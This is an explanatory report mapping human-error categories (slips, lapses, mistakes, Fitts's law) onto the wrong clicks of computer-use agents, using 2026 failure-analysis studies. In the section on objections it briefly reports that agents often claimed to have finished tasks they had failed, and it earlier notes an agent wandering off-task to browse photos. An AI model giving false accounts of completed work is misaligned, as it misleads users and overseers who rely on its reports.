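# Human slips, lapses and mistakes, and the misclicks of computer-use agents

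## How an agent clicks, and how psychologists sort human errors

A computer-use agent is an AI model that operates a graphical interface by reading the screen and issuing clicks, drags and keystrokes. It works in browsers, mail clients and spreadsheets that were designed for people and include protections against human error, such as confirmation dialogs, the undo command and the gap between Delete and neighbouring buttons. These protections draw on several decades of psychological research into why people do things they didn't intend. It is unclear how much of that research applies to agents, because they produce clicks through a different process.

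Anthropic's *Developing a computer use model*, the post that accompanied the October 2024 launch of computer use for its model Claude, describes an early wrong click. While staff were recording demonstrations, Claude "accidentally clicked to stop a long-running screen recording", and they lost all the footage. In another demonstration, it left a coding task and started looking through photographs of Yellowstone National Park. At the time, Claude could not yet drag, and it scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks on which people score about 70 to 75%.

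Anthropic did not give a cause for the lost recording, and "accidentally" could describe several different events. The model may have aimed at another control and hit the stop button, or mistaken the stop button for something else. It may have had nothing left in memory showing that the recording needed to continue, or it may have concluded that the recording was finished. A bigger gap between buttons would have helped only if the click had missed its target, and a reminder only if the model had lost track of the recording. To keep these cases apart, this report uses "wrong click" for any click that does not serve the task, whatever its cause, and "misclick" for a click that lands on something other than the control the agent meant to press.

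### One step of an agent

An agent works in a loop, and the survey *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) writes one turn of it compactly:

a_t ∼ π(g, o_t, m_t)

Here g is the user's goal, o_t is what the agent observes of the interface at step t, m_t is what it has kept from earlier steps, and a_t is the next action. The policy π is the model that produces a_t from g, o_t and m_t. The sign ∼ means that a_t is drawn from a probability distribution, so the same screen can produce a different click on a second run.

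Anthropic's *Computer use tool*, the company's current documentation for developers, gives an example of a turn. A user asks for a picture of a cat on the desktop. The model, which already has a screenshot, replies with a sentence saying it will open the web browser, a request to left-click at (512, 742), and a request for a new screenshot. A program written by the developer receives the requests, performs the click on a virtual desktop and sends back the results. The cycle repeats until the model replies without requesting any action.

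When the model asks for a screenshot, the program returns an image, but Anthropic tells developers that a short text such as "OK" is enough for a click. That "OK" confirms that a click took place at (512, 742), but not what was there. Only the next screenshot can show whether the browser opened, and Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes proceeds as if an action had succeeded without checking. The model can also send several actions at once, such as clicking the search box, typing "pictures of cats" and taking a screenshot. The text then goes into whatever the click focused. The program is supposed to halt the rest of the batch if an action fails to run, but a click on the wrong field still runs, so the typing goes ahead.

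Some misclicks originate outside the model. Click coordinates are measured in pixels from the top left corner of the screenshot, so a program that shrinks the screenshot before sending it has to scale the model's coordinates back up. Macs often produce screenshots at twice the resolution of the screen's own coordinates. A button at pixel (1000, 600) in such a screenshot is at (500, 300) in the coordinates the mouse uses, so a program that skips the conversion will click far from a target the model located correctly. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude*, the most common cause of poor click accuracy is sending screenshots at native resolution without scaling them. The nearest human equivalent is missing a target because a touchscreen is badly calibrated, which is not a psychological error. Timing can also cause misclicks. Chen and Wang (2026) show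 in *One Step, Four Clocks* that a click that was right for the screen the agent saw can be wrong for the screen it lands on.

For the agent in *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (2026), m_t covers the five most recent screenshots and a structured history of the session. When the model picks its next click, it has no access to anything that appeared only in older screenshots and was not recorded in the history. The agent stops when the model issues a stop action or after 50 steps.

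Agents also differ in the input they receive. Some receive only pixels and answer in coordinates. Others also receive a list of the controls on the screen, taken from the page's code or from the accessibility tree, the structured description of a window that operating systems maintain for screen readers. If the list is numbered, the model can answer with a number instead of a position. *DSAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark of data-science work on a real desktop, supports both a screenshot-only setting and one that adds the accessibility tree. It uses the combination by default, on the grounds that this improves the precision of grounding, the step that turns a described target ("the Save button") into a place on the screen or an element in the page.

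An agent that picks an element by its number in a list can choose the wrong element, but it cannot miss the right one by a few pixels. Parsing a page's code to build the list tends to break on web applications that keep rewriting themselves, and *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) gives this as the reason some web agents went back to screenshots. Screenshots, however, usually do not encode whether a control is enabled, selected or focused, according to *Tactile* (2026), a paper on giving agents structured access to interfaces.

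Finally, systems differ in which model does the grounding. A single model such as UI-TARS handles perception, reasoning and the choice of coordinates together. Other systems pair a planner, which writes a description of the target, with a separate grounding model, which finds the target on the screen. Agent S3, which Chen and Wang use as their comparison, makes separate calls for reflection, reasoning and grounding. The separate calls take longer, but they leave a written description of the target that an investigator can compare with where the click landed.

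*Tactile* also lists the ways a step can go wrong: an outdated observation, an ambiguous choice of target, a faulty conversion of coordinates, keyboard focus in the wrong place, an application that does not respond, or a weak check afterwards. This list sorts errors by the part of the system that failed, whereas psychologists started from the person's intention.

### Slips, lapses and mistakes

James Reason, the psychologist whose terms most safety work now uses, sorts errors by what the person intended and what happened in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a chapter of his book *The Human Contribution*. If the person did not intend to act, the movement was involuntary and does not count as an error. If the person intended to act but the action did not go as planned, the error was a slip or a lapse. If the action went as planned but did not achieve its goal, the plan was inadequate,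 and Reason calls that a mistake.

In a slip, the person intends the right action but carries out a different one. In a lapse, the person forgets a step, a goal or an instruction. In a mistake, the person acts as intended, but the intention or plan is wrong. Reason gives medical examples of all three. A physician who writes a prescription for 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has made a slip. A nurse who delivers a dose late has had a lapse. A physician who uses the wrong formula to adjust an antibiotic for a patient with kidney trouble has made a mistake, even if he calculates carefully.

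The same questions can be applied to an agent's clicks, at least in theory. Suppose a user asks an agent to save a report under a new name and close it. If the model writes that it will press Save but the click lands on Delete, that looks like a slip. If it closes the window without renaming the report because the instruction has dropped out of view, that looks like a lapse. If it presses Archive because it believes that archiving is how this program saves files, the error is a mistake, since the click landed where the model intended.

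The word "intended" is hard to apply to an agent. A person can be asked what they intended, but for an agent the most accessible evidence is the text it produced before acting, such as the sentence about opening the browser, and that text may be incomplete. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents' errors by four cognitive functions performed in sequence, with the caveat that the categories describe observable flaws in output or behaviour and do not presume a human-like mind. The same caveat applies wherever "slip" or "lapse" describes an agent's error below.

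### Norman's schemas

Reason's questions sort errors but do not explain them. Donald Norman, then a psychologist at the University of California, San Diego, proposed a mechanism. In *Categorization of Action Slips* (1981), he examined roughly 1,000 incidents, 200 of them from his own collection, and asked what kind of system would produce these particular types of error.

Norman's basic unit is the schema, an organised piece of memory that can direct a piece of behaviour. An intention is the highest-level schema, or parent. It activates child schemas for the parts of the action, which may activate children of their own. An active schema takes effect only when the situation matches its trigger conditions closely enough. Norman assumes that the more active a schema is, the less exact the match has to be. Many schemas are active at any moment, since people talk, plan and listen to the radio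 while they do something else.

His example is his own drive home from the university. He needs to intend only "drive home", and the braking, steering and turns follow automatically. To go to the fish store, which lies along almost the same route, he has to set up an extra schema that fires at one particular junction. If that schema is not active enough when he gets there, the stronger schema for driving home continues, and he finds himself "home, fishless". Skill makes this slip possible, because a driver who had to think about every turn would be slower but would still get to the store.

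In the model, a slip can arise at three points. The first is when a person forms an intention. Norman places mode errors here, in which the person misjudges the state a system is in, along with description errors, in which the person specifies an act too loosely and performs it on the wrong object. For example, someone might put the lid of the sugar bowl on a coffee cup with an opening of the same size.

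Norman's second source of slips is the activation of schemas. A familiar routine can take over, as in the fish store example, or something in view can interfere. One man standing outside a visitor's room meant to phone the secretary with the room number, but dialled the room number instead. A schema can also lose activation before it is carried out. One of Norman's informants found himself staring into the refrigerator, wondering why he was there. Reason would call that a lapse, but Norman has no separate class for lapses and counts it as a slip.

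Finally, the right schemas can be active but fire at the wrong moment, or never. A runner who was counting steps planned to wish an approaching woman good morning. She spoke first, and the runner replied, "Thirty-three." Several students made a similar error at a computer. On their system, the break key stopped a program, and a percent sign then appeared on the screen. The students typed the percent sign themselves.

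The theory rests on these anecdotes, and Norman acknowledged their limits. Observers choose what to write down, and most slips have several causes at once. He declined to give percentages because he thought they would mislead. One of his examples, a man who picked up the office telephone and bellowed "Come in" at it, could be a mode error or the intrusion of a habit. The classification is a set of hypotheses about the sources of slips, and a single incident often fits more than one.

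Its first group does not fit the distinction people often draw between slips as errors of execution and mistakes as errors of planning. Norman describes an experimental text editor in which typing the word "edit" while the editor was waiting for commands destroyed the entire manuscript and then the ability to undo the damage. The typist planned to type the word and typed it correctly. In Norman's analysis, the intention, the specification of the act and its performance were all in order, but the typist had misread the situation. The action went as planned, so by Reason's second question it ought to be a mistake, yet Norman calls it a slip. He excludes from slips only errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems, so some errors in forming an intention count as slips and others do not. Calvin University's course text on human error also classes such mode errors as slips, but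 as failures to execute a learned procedure, caused by misreading the state of the interface.

When an agent is built from a planner and a grounding model, the planner can cause errors that resemble slips, so we can't simply call the planner's errors mistakes and the grounding model's errors slips. Suppose the planner writes "click the blue button" for a screen with two blue buttons, and the grounding model picks the wrong one. The agent has made something very like a description error, which Norman classes as a slip, but the fault is in the planner's ambiguous instruction.

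Norman argues in his paper that to catch a slip, a person must compare what happened with what he intended at the same level of description. A van driver wanted a passenger to adjust the mirror but said "window", and kept asking for the window through several rounds of confusion. Norman explains that whatever monitored the driver's speech was checking whether "window" came out properly, which it did. The "OK" that an agent receives after a click is a similar check, since it concerns the movement of the mouse rather than the file the agent meant to act on.

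### Rasmussen's levels

Norman left out faulty decisions and problem solving. To include them, Reason drew on the work of Jens Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied industrial plant operators. In *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge* (1983), Rasmussen distinguished three levels at which people control their actions.

Skill-based behaviour follows a statement of intention and then runs smoothly without conscious attention. People usually cannot describe how they do it. At the rule-based level, a person in a familiar situation performs these routines in a sequence set by a stored rule, which may come from experience, a colleague or something like a cookbook. The person can generally report the rule. Knowledge-based behaviour begins when no stored rule applies. The person then has to state the goal explicitly, work out a plan from a mental model of how the system functions, and test it mentally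 or by trial and error. The levels operate together, and Rasmussen concedes that the boundary between skill-based and rule-based behaviour is indistinct because it shifts with training and attention.

A single instrument reading can serve at any of these levels, which he considered dangerous. He quotes operators of the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, who testified before Congress about the accident there. One had interpreted a high level on a gauge as the emergency procedure required, but the procedure was written for accidents the designers had foreseen, and they had not foreseen this one. Another said the crew kept trying to decide which procedure applied, when nobody had written one for what was happening. They were looking for a rule when they needed to reason from how the plant worked.

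Reason joined the two lines of work. He placed slips and lapses at the skill-based level, where the plan is fine but a routine action goes wrong. He split mistakes into two kinds, because a person can go wrong by following a rule or by having none. A doctor who sends a feverish child home during a flu epidemic, and misses the meningitis, has misapplied a normally good rule, which Reason calls a rule-based mistake. A junior doctor who does not know that kidney patients need a different dose makes a knowledge-based mistake. Both kinds are harder to notice than slips. In a passage that the Flight Safety Foundation reproduces, Reason points out that the ideal plan is not always obvious, so a mistake can go unnoticed for long periods and still be debated after someone has spotted it.

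An agent's outputs may resemble these levels of human behaviour only superficially. The agent gives the coordinates (512, 742) without explaining how it found them, much as a person makes a skilled movement, and its sentence about opening the browser reads like a person reporting a rule. But people reach the skill-based level through practice, which lets them do a task without attending to it. An agent built on a single model produces the sentence and the coordinates by the same kind of computation, and nothing in the documentation suggests that a routine click gets less attention than a difficult one. We would have to look at agents' errors to find out whether they err as if they had a skill-based level.

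### Why the kind of error matters

Sorting human errors by type helps in choosing a remedy. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) advises companies that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, because they occur in tasks people know well enough to do without concentrating. Better design can make them rarer and their consequences milder. For mistakes, HSE's main remedy is training based on good procedures. *Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish regulator HSA, adds checklists, independent cross-checks, alarms and fewer interruptions to the remedies for slips and lapses. Telling people to take more care does not work for any of these errors, and HSE's *Reducing error and influencing behaviour* (1999) calls it "quite wrong" to think that this is the answer.

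Interface designers go further and match a remedy to each kind of slip. Calvin University's text recommends avoiding common command sequences that begin the same way, so that users don't slip from one into another out of habit. To prevent description errors, it recommends making different things look different and keeping dangerous commands away from common ones. For mode errors, it recommends removing modes or making them impossible to overlook. These remedies would not have helped the physician with the wrong formula. HSE also warns that some errors are hard to place in a single category and may need several measures at once.

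Training does not cure people's slips, because slips come with the skill that training produces. To stop people from clicking beside a button, a designer would have to enlarge it. With a computer-use agent, a developer may be able to train this slip away. Claude learned to point through training. Anthropic reported in 2024 that teaching the model to count pixels accurately was critical, and that it had difficulty giving mouse commands without this skill.

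## Deciding whether an agent's wrong click was a slip, a lapse or a mistake

Before a developer can train an agent to avoid a slip, an investigator has to establish that the wrong click was a slip. The investigator works from a log of the run, which contains the user's instruction, the text the model wrote at each step, the action it issued, and the screenshots from before and after. The screenshots matter in judging a run. Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, had two language models judge 150 runs that benchmarks had scored as failures. Without the screenshots, one model changed 12 of its verdicts and the other changed 13.

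The investigator first has to find the step where the error began, since a run that ends in a wrong spreadsheet may have gone wrong thirty clicks earlier. In *CUADebug* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study of 204 failed runs, annotators worked backwards from the final failure to the earliest step that introduced a new error, skipping steps that were wrong only because of an earlier error. The investigator also has to rule out causes outside the model, such as coordinates that the surrounding program failed to rescale.

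### Four questions

Once the step is known, four questions sort the error:

1. What target did the agent state?
2. Did the action hit that target?
3. Was the target right for the task?
4. Had the agent dropped information that it needed to choose the right one?

The investigator can answer the first question from the sentence that the model writes with its action, and can learn little without it. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (Choi, Ko and colleagues, 2026) shows an agent that should have been working on the second page but clicked the thumbnail of the third. If the agent wrote "open page 2", the click missed its target. If it wrote "open page 3", it was trying to open the wrong page, and the investigator still has to find out why.

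To answer the second question, the investigator marks the click's coordinates on the screenshot the model saw and looks at what lies under the mark. Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, automated this step with a critic, a second model that checks each action before the computer carries it out. They gave the critic screenshots with a marker at the proposed coordinates. Earlier critics relied on the agent's sentence stating its intention, so they could approve a misplaced click because the intention was sensible. To prevent this, Lee and colleagues hid the sentence in 30% of their critic's training examples. The investigator also checks that the kind of action matches the intention, because a single click on a file that needs a double click also fails to do what the agent meant.

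If an agent chose the right target but its click missed, the error was a slip. An agent can also choose the wrong target and then miss it. The investigator then has two errors to classify, and with better aim the agent would still have clicked the wrong target.

If the action hit a target that was wrong for the task, the investigator uses the fourth question to tell a lapse from a mistake. They look for information that the agent once had, such as an instruction or the result of an earlier step, but ignored in its later text. The error was a lapse if they find any; otherwise the agent judged wrongly, which is a mistake.

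Lapses are the hardest of the three to prove. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason divides memory failures into three stages, in which a person never takes the material in, loses it from storage, or fails to recall it when needed. An investigator can identify the first two from an agent's log by checking whether a fact ever entered the agent's history and whether it was still there when the model chose its click. If the fact was still in the model's input but had no effect, the log doesn't show whether the model overlooked it or considered it and rejected it.

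### Four cases

In an illustration by Choi and colleagues, a user wants a "dissolve" transition on the first slide of a presentation. Two versions of an agent write the same comment, "click the Slide Transition icon on the right", but one clicks at (1888, 438) and the other at (1614, 489), about 280 pixels away. Only one click lands on the icon. The version that missed had named the right target, so its error was a slip.

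Suppose an agent is looking for a file. It opens a folder called SpecialProjects, finds it empty and moves on. Ten steps later it writes that it will look in SpecialProjects and double-clicks the folder again. The click hits the stated target, but the target is wrong because the agent had already ruled it out. The earlier result is in the log and the agent doesn't mention it later, so this is a lapse. To prevent such repetition, Lee and colleagues have their critic keep a running summary of what the agent has done. One sample entry records that the agent has opened the Downloads directory and confirmed that SpecialProjects is empty.

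In another of Choi and colleagues' examples, an agent has to create a folder, but the command isn't visible on the screen. The agent presses Ctrl+Shift+B, which shows or hides the browser's bookmarks bar. If it pressed these keys to create the folder, the error was a mistake, because the agent pressed the keys it intended to and forgot nothing, but was wrong about what the shortcut does. Reason would probably call this the application of a bad rule. His own example is a technician who rewired a signal box shortly before the Clapham rail disaster and had acquired the habit of bending old wires back instead of removing them.

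The fourth case is ambiguous even though the evidence is complete. Zhang and colleagues describe an agent that had to draw a line chart of monthly sales in a spreadsheet. At step 21, it reasoned that the chart type "Points and Lines" was already selected, but the screenshot showed "Points Only" highlighted. The agent continued through the chart wizard and produced a chart of unconnected points.

By the four questions, this is a mistake, because the agent meant to move on, did so, and had forgotten nothing. But Reason counts the misidentification of objects and signals among slips and lapses, as when train drivers see a red signal as green because they are used to a green one at that point on the line. The two annotators of the chart case chose the same step and the same label, misrecognition, with high confidence, so the doubt is only about which human category the error belongs to. It is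 better for an investigator to record such cases as misreadings of the screen than to force them into one of the three classes, since a clearer highlight might have helped here and a bigger button would not.

### How the 2026 taxonomies draw the line

Researchers mostly classify agents' failures by the part of the agent's loop involved, but some of their boundaries are close to the psychological ones. Choi and colleagues use "grounding error" for something that is almost exactly a slip. They count a failure as a grounding error only if the agent's reasoning named the right target and the action missed it. If the reasoning named the wrong target, they count it as either a "cognitive failure", which covers misunderstood goals and steps, or a "visual state misunderstanding". They use another class, "hidden operation blindness", for cases like the bookmark shortcut, where the necessary command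 is out of sight. They have no class for memory failures, so a forgotten instruction would have to count as a cognitive failure.

*OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) does separate memory errors from other kinds. Its collection of 1,019 runs, 57% of them failures, was built to test how well AI models judge agents' work. Human annotators tagged each failed run with one or more kinds of error: reasoning and planning, action, perception, or memory. Reasoning and planning errors appeared in 86% of the failed runs, but since a run could have several tags, we can't tell from that figure how often they came first.

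Dong and colleagues put wrong clicks and lost context together under "execution and grounding", much as Reason treats slips and lapses as failures to carry out a sound plan. Of the 122 runs they judged to be genuine failures, 43 failed in planning and 17 in execution. The 17 were nine grounding errors, six wrong tool arguments and two losses of context. The largest group, 48 runs, failed in verification, meaning that the agent stopped too early, skipped a check or didn't notice that an action had done nothing. One agent, for example, clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page kept showing "No Results".

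Verification failures have no separate class among slips, lapses and mistakes. Reason treats monitoring as a stage of every action, along with planning, storing the intention and executing it. A failure to monitor usually leaves some other error uncorrected. The agent that clicked 27 times made one ineffective click, then 26 more because it hadn't noticed that the first did nothing. Dong and colleagues count such repetition as a planning failure if the agent could not think of an alternative, and as a verification failure if it had a workable plan but didn't notice that its action had no effect.

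| Taxonomy | Nearest to slips | Nearest to lapses | Nearest to mistakes | Misreading the screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Grounding error | No separate class | Cognitive failure, hidden operation blindness | Visual state misunderstanding |
| Sun and colleagues | Action errors | Memory errors | Reasoning and planning errors | Perception errors |
| Dong and colleagues | Grounding failures | State loss | Planning failures | No separate class |
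| Zhang and colleagues | Grounding and interaction, action-intent misalignment | Context loss, memory hallucination | Most other reasoning and control errors | Perception errors |

### The causes of 204 failed runs

Zhang and colleagues published the most detailed of these counts, covering 204 failed runs on OSWorld, the test of everyday computer tasks. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced 144 of them, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 produced 30 each. Two researchers from a team of six examined each run, identified the step that caused the failure and gave it one label. They attributed 110 failures to task reasoning and control, 36 to perception, 25 to grounding and interaction, and 13 to the system or the benchmark. In the remaining 20, the task was impossible by design, and the agent attempted it when it should have reported the problem.

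Before discussing their differences, the two researchers labeling each run agreed on the broad category 94.6% of the time, on the exact step 85.8% of the time, and on the subtype equally often. These figures probably overstate how reliably people can apply the taxonomy, because the annotators could see a machine's proposed diagnosis while they worked, which makes agreement more likely. Dong and colleagues had their two language models label runs without seeing each other's answers, and found much weaker agreement on causes. On Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two judges agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree, the models scored 0.71 on whether a run had really failed but only 0.41 on why.

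The figure of 110 looks like a count of mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues define "reasoning and control" broadly enough to take in all three human types. It includes nine runs in which the action did not match the agent's stated plan, two in which the agent lost earlier information and two in which it "remembered" something that had not happened. The first nine look like slips and the other four like lapses. Sorting all the subtypes by their published definitions gives a rough conversion:

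| Human type | Subtypes in CUADebug | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | Wrong coordinates or element (21), wrong click, drag or typing method (4), action-intent misalignment (9) | 34 |
| Lapse | Context loss (2), memory hallucination (2) | 4 |
| Mistake | Faulty breakdown of the task (23), wasteful strategy (21), impossible task attempted (20), progress misjudged (18), impossible plan (2) | 84 |
| Depends on the case | Perception (36), wrong parameters (15), ignored constraint (11), outcome misread (7) | 69 |
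| Not the agent's error | System and benchmark problems (13) | 13 |

A third of the runs can't be classified from the label alone. An agent that ignores a constraint may have forgotten it or misunderstood it, and an agent that enters the wrong number may have mistyped it or believed that number was correct. The count of four lapses is a minimum, since an agent that stops too early may have forgotten a remaining step. Someone would have to check the logs and ask the fourth question about each run.

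The share of errors that resemble slips also differs between models. Grounding and interaction errors caused 11 of Claude's 144 failures, about 8%, but six of Gemini's 30 and eight of Qwen's 30. Samples of 30 are too small to rank the models. Newer models have since replaced Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the current shares may be different.

The nine runs with action-intent misalignment (four from Claude, four from Gemini and one from Qwen) make up 4.4% of the failures. They give a first but narrow measure of the gap between what agents write and what they do. If an agent writes "Save" and clicks beside the button, the annotators record a grounding error, although its words and its action differ there too. They also labelled only the step that caused each failure, so the count leaves out mismatches that the agent corrected and those in successful runs. A developer therefore cannot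 use it to estimate how often a click will differ from what the agent wrote just before it.

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether a model could develop a taxonomy on its own. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the Claude failures one at a time, with no categories to start from. After each diagnosis, the model could add a new subtype, reuse an existing one, refine its definition, split it or merge it with another. The researchers ran this four times, with the cases in a different random order each time. No two of the resulting taxonomies shared a subtype name. The only run to cover all 144 cases ended with 40 subtypes and was still adding more.

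Part of that disagreement is about wording. When another model translated the machine-made categories into the human ones, each run recovered between 15% and 28% of the human subtypes, and the four together recovered about 40%. Three of the four runs stopped after 47 to 55 cases, which also limits what they could have found. Even so, the model's categories depended on the order in which it received the failures. Reason writes that different taxonomies serve different purposes, and a model told only to sort failures has no particular purpose to guide it. A designer deciding whether to move a button, for example, has a reason to separate clicks that missed the intended target from clicks where the intended target was itself wrong.

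Models can't yet reliably apply the human categories either. On the Claude failures, the best automatic method matched the annotators' broad category in 61.1% of cases, and no method got both the subtype and the step right in more than 19.4%. These imperfect diagnoses still roughly doubled the agent's success when it retried the failed tasks.

### Why human and agent counts differ

Accident records for people give a different ranking. The ATSB, Australia's transport safety investigator, found that skill-based errors were the most common unsafe act by aircrew in both Australian and US aviation accidents, followed by decision errors. In the conversion above, slips and lapses account for 38 of the 204 failed runs, or 19%. The two counts measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people mostly err in carrying out actions and agents mostly in planning them.

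The ranking of human error types by number depends heavily on how often people do routine things. *Human Error* (2005), a page of notes on Reason's 1990 book, reproduces his comparison of the three levels. Skill-based errors can be numerous yet make up a small proportion of the opportunities for them, while mistakes are fewer but occur in a large proportion of the situations that call for problem solving. Suppose a worker performs 1,000 routine actions and slips in 20 of them, then solves 10 unfamiliar problems and gets 5 wrong. Slips are 80% of the worker's errors, yet the chance of error is 2% for a routine action and 50% for a problem. *Skills, rules and knowledge in aircraft maintenance*, a study of 99 errors reported by 72 mechanics, likewise attributes the large number of skill-based errors in accident records to the many opportunities people have to make them at work.

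An agent that takes 50 steps has up to 50 chances to misclick and perhaps only a few to choose a bad plan. A useful comparison of the two errors would need the agent's error rate for each kind of opportunity. Nobody can calculate these rates from CUADebug, because the annotators labelled one step in each failed run and none in the successful ones.

The agent figures also include only errors that ruined a task. According to Reason's comparison, people usually detect their skill-based errors quickly. If agents also notice some of their misclicks and click again, a count of failures will leave those slips out. This can't be the whole explanation, because the aviation figures also come from events that ended badly, and skill-based errors are still the most common type there. But a pilot close to the ground may have no time to correct a slip, while an agent that has opened the wrong menu can usually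 close it.

Finally, classifications differ on where misread screens belong. If we follow Reason and count them among the slips and lapses, the skill-based share of the CUADebug failures almost doubles, from 38 runs (19%) to 74 (36%).

### Objections to the test

The four questions rely on the text an agent writes before it acts, and that text may not show what caused the action. A model might write "click Save" but produce coordinates for Delete because of a feature of the screen it never mentioned. The investigator would record a slip, even though the sentence may have played no part in choosing the click.

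People's accounts of their own actions have a similar weakness. Rasmussen observed that people usually can't describe how they perform a skilled action, but psychologists still learned a good deal from their reports. The investigator should compare an agent's text with its click rather than simply trust the text. Automated judges tend to trust the text too much. Sun and colleagues found that AI models assessing agents' runs relied more on the agent's narrative than on the screen, and often accepted its claim to have finished a task that it had failed.

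The link between words and click is clearer in systems where a planner works with a separate grounding model, because the planner's description is the grounding model's instruction and so helps determine where the click goes. For a single model, an investigator could change the target named in the sentence, run the step again from the same screenshot, and see whether the click moves. If it doesn't, the sentence is poor evidence of what the agent was aiming at. Lapses and mistakes would then be the hardest to tell apart, because in both the sentence and the click agree, and only the reasoning can show why the agent chose that target.

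A related objection is that if a single neural network produces both the sentence naming the target and the coordinates of the click, it may have no separate execution stage, and so no finished intention for that stage to carry out badly. This is a good reason not to adopt Norman's theory of schemas along with his vocabulary. But "slip" can still describe a case where the agent stated one target and acted on another, whatever the network's internal structure.

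The descriptive categories are more useful if different kinds of failure don't all rise and fall together, and Choi and colleagues have some evidence that they don't. They gave an agent based on GPT-5.4-mini full screenshots from earlier runs as a form of memory and compared its failures on OSWorld with those of the same agent without them. With the screenshots, the share of tasks with a cognitive failure fell from 82.6% to 75.0%, while the share with a grounding error rose from 27.5% to 36.1%. Choi and colleagues think the screenshots helped the agent understand its situation but also gave it a lot of irrelevant visual detail, which made it worse at finding the target.

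The result is consistent with the idea that a single model can fail separately at choosing a target and at clicking it accurately, but doesn't establish this. Another language model assigned the labels, and a task could have several. An agent that plans better may also reach more steps at which it can misclick, which would produce more grounding errors even if its clicks were just as accurate.

Erik Hollnagel, a Danish safety researcher, objects to the word "error" because, he argues, people apply it once they know the outcome was bad, to behaviour that would have passed as normal if things had gone well. According to *Perspectives on Human Error*, those in charge of workplaces then tend to blame erratic people, so they remove or retrain them and add procedures, while researchers who study the surrounding system explain the cause differently.

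Benchmarks for agents partly support this objection. Dong and colleagues found that 23 of the 150 failures they recorded (15.3%) were not the agent's fault. In 16, the agent had done the task but the automatic checker rejected the result. The other seven tasks were broken. One, for example, required the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery information. An investigator who started from the FAIL result and searched those logs for the agent's error might well have found something to blame.

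Hindsight affects the second question least, because whether a click will land on the stated target doesn't depend on how the task turns out. Lee and colleagues' critic judges this before the click takes place. Reason himself warns against inferring the size of an error from the size of its consequences. Switching on the kettle when you meant to switch on the toaster is mildly embarrassing, while an operator's slip with a control at Chernobyl in 1986 was part of the chain of events that led to the explosion.

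Hindsight is more likely to bias the judgment of whether the target was right for the task, because the investigator already knows what the click led to. A fairer judgment would rest on the instruction and the information the agent had at that step. If nothing on the screen indicated that a button labelled "Archive" would delete the file, an agent that pressed it to store a copy made a mistake in Reason's sense, but a careful person could have made the same one, and the label is partly to blame.

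## Fitts's law and why agents miss their targets

When a person means to press one button and hits the space beside it, designers usually start their explanation from Fitts's law, which the American psychologist Paul Fitts published in 1954. The law relates the time a person takes to reach a target to the target's size and distance. Klar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *An Active Inference Model of Mouse Point-and-Click Behaviour*, give it in its usual version, the Shannon form:

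MT = a + b log₂(1 + D/W)

MT is the movement time, D is the distance from the cursor to the target, and W is the target's width along the line of movement. The constants a and b come from measurements of a particular person using a particular device. Researchers call the logarithm the index of difficulty and measure it in bits.

If a button is 100 pixels wide and 700 pixels from the cursor, the index of difficulty is log₂(1 + 7), or 3 bits. If a is 0.2 seconds and b is 0.15 seconds per bit (round numbers for illustration), the movement takes 0.65 seconds. Shrinking the button to 20 pixels raises the difficulty to about 5.2 bits and the time to 0.98 seconds.

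### How hurrying causes misses

Fitts's law predicts how long a movement takes, not whether it ends on the target. Misses come from trading accuracy for speed, since people who hurry scatter their clicks more widely. Experimenters usually ask participants to be both fast and accurate, but people may favour one without meaning to, as *Improving Data Quality via Pre-Task Participant Screening in Crowdsourced GUI Experiments* (2026) points out. Two participants with the same movement times can therefore have quite different error rates.

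To compare them fairly, researchers replace the target's real width with its effective width, which is based on how widely the person's clicks spread. They assume the clicks form a bell curve, or Gaussian distribution, and multiply its standard deviation σ by 4.133. A band of that width around the centre contains about 96% of a bell curve, so a person would miss a target exactly that wide about 4% of the time. If the effective width is larger than the real one, the person was hurrying. Researchers are still refining the calculation for clicks that scatter in two dimensions, as in *Normalizing Speed-accuracy Biases in 2D Pointing Tasks* (2026).

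In 2008, Jacob Wobbrock and colleagues used this relation to predict errors, in *An Error Model for Pointing Based on Fitts' Law*. The reasoning runs from the time a person took to the chance of a miss:

1. Solve Fitts's law for the effective width: Wₑ = D / (2^((MT − a)/b) − 1).
2. Divide by 4.133 to get σ.
3. Work out how much of the bell curve falls outside the real target: P(miss) = 1 − erf(W/(2√2σ)).

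The error function, erf, gives the share of a bell curve that lies within a given distance of its centre. In the example above, a person who takes the full 0.65 seconds to reach the 100-pixel button has an effective width of 100 pixels and misses about 4% of the time. If they take only 0.5 seconds, the effective width grows to 233 pixels and they miss about 38% of the time.

People can compensate for a distant target by taking longer, so distance need not make them less accurate. *Exploring Pointer Enhancement Techniques for Target Selection on Large Curved Display* (2025) found in an experiment that target width significantly affected people's accuracy on a large curved screen, but the distance the cursor had to travel did not.

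People rarely miss a target that is large enough. *Skewed Dual Normal Distribution Model* (2026), a study of touchscreens, cites earlier experiments in which people hit more than 99% of targets larger than 7.62 or 9 millimetres. The targets in the study's own experiment were about 15.6 millimetres tall, and participants tapped above or below them only 29 times in 16,200 trials.

### An agent has no cursor to steer

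Klar and colleagues show one way Fitts's law can arise. They built a simulated user that controls the acceleration of a cursor along a line and presses a virtual mouse button. It receives the cursor's position with random noise and a delay of 100 milliseconds, so it must estimate the cursor's current position. It clicks once that estimate makes a hit likely enough. Like people, it often makes short corrective movements when a target is small or far away.

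The simulated user's movement times followed Fitts's law with the same slope b as a human participant's but a smaller constant a. Klar and colleagues had fitted the parameters by hand to that one participant, so the result shows that noisy and delayed perception can produce the law but doesn't prove that it does so in people.

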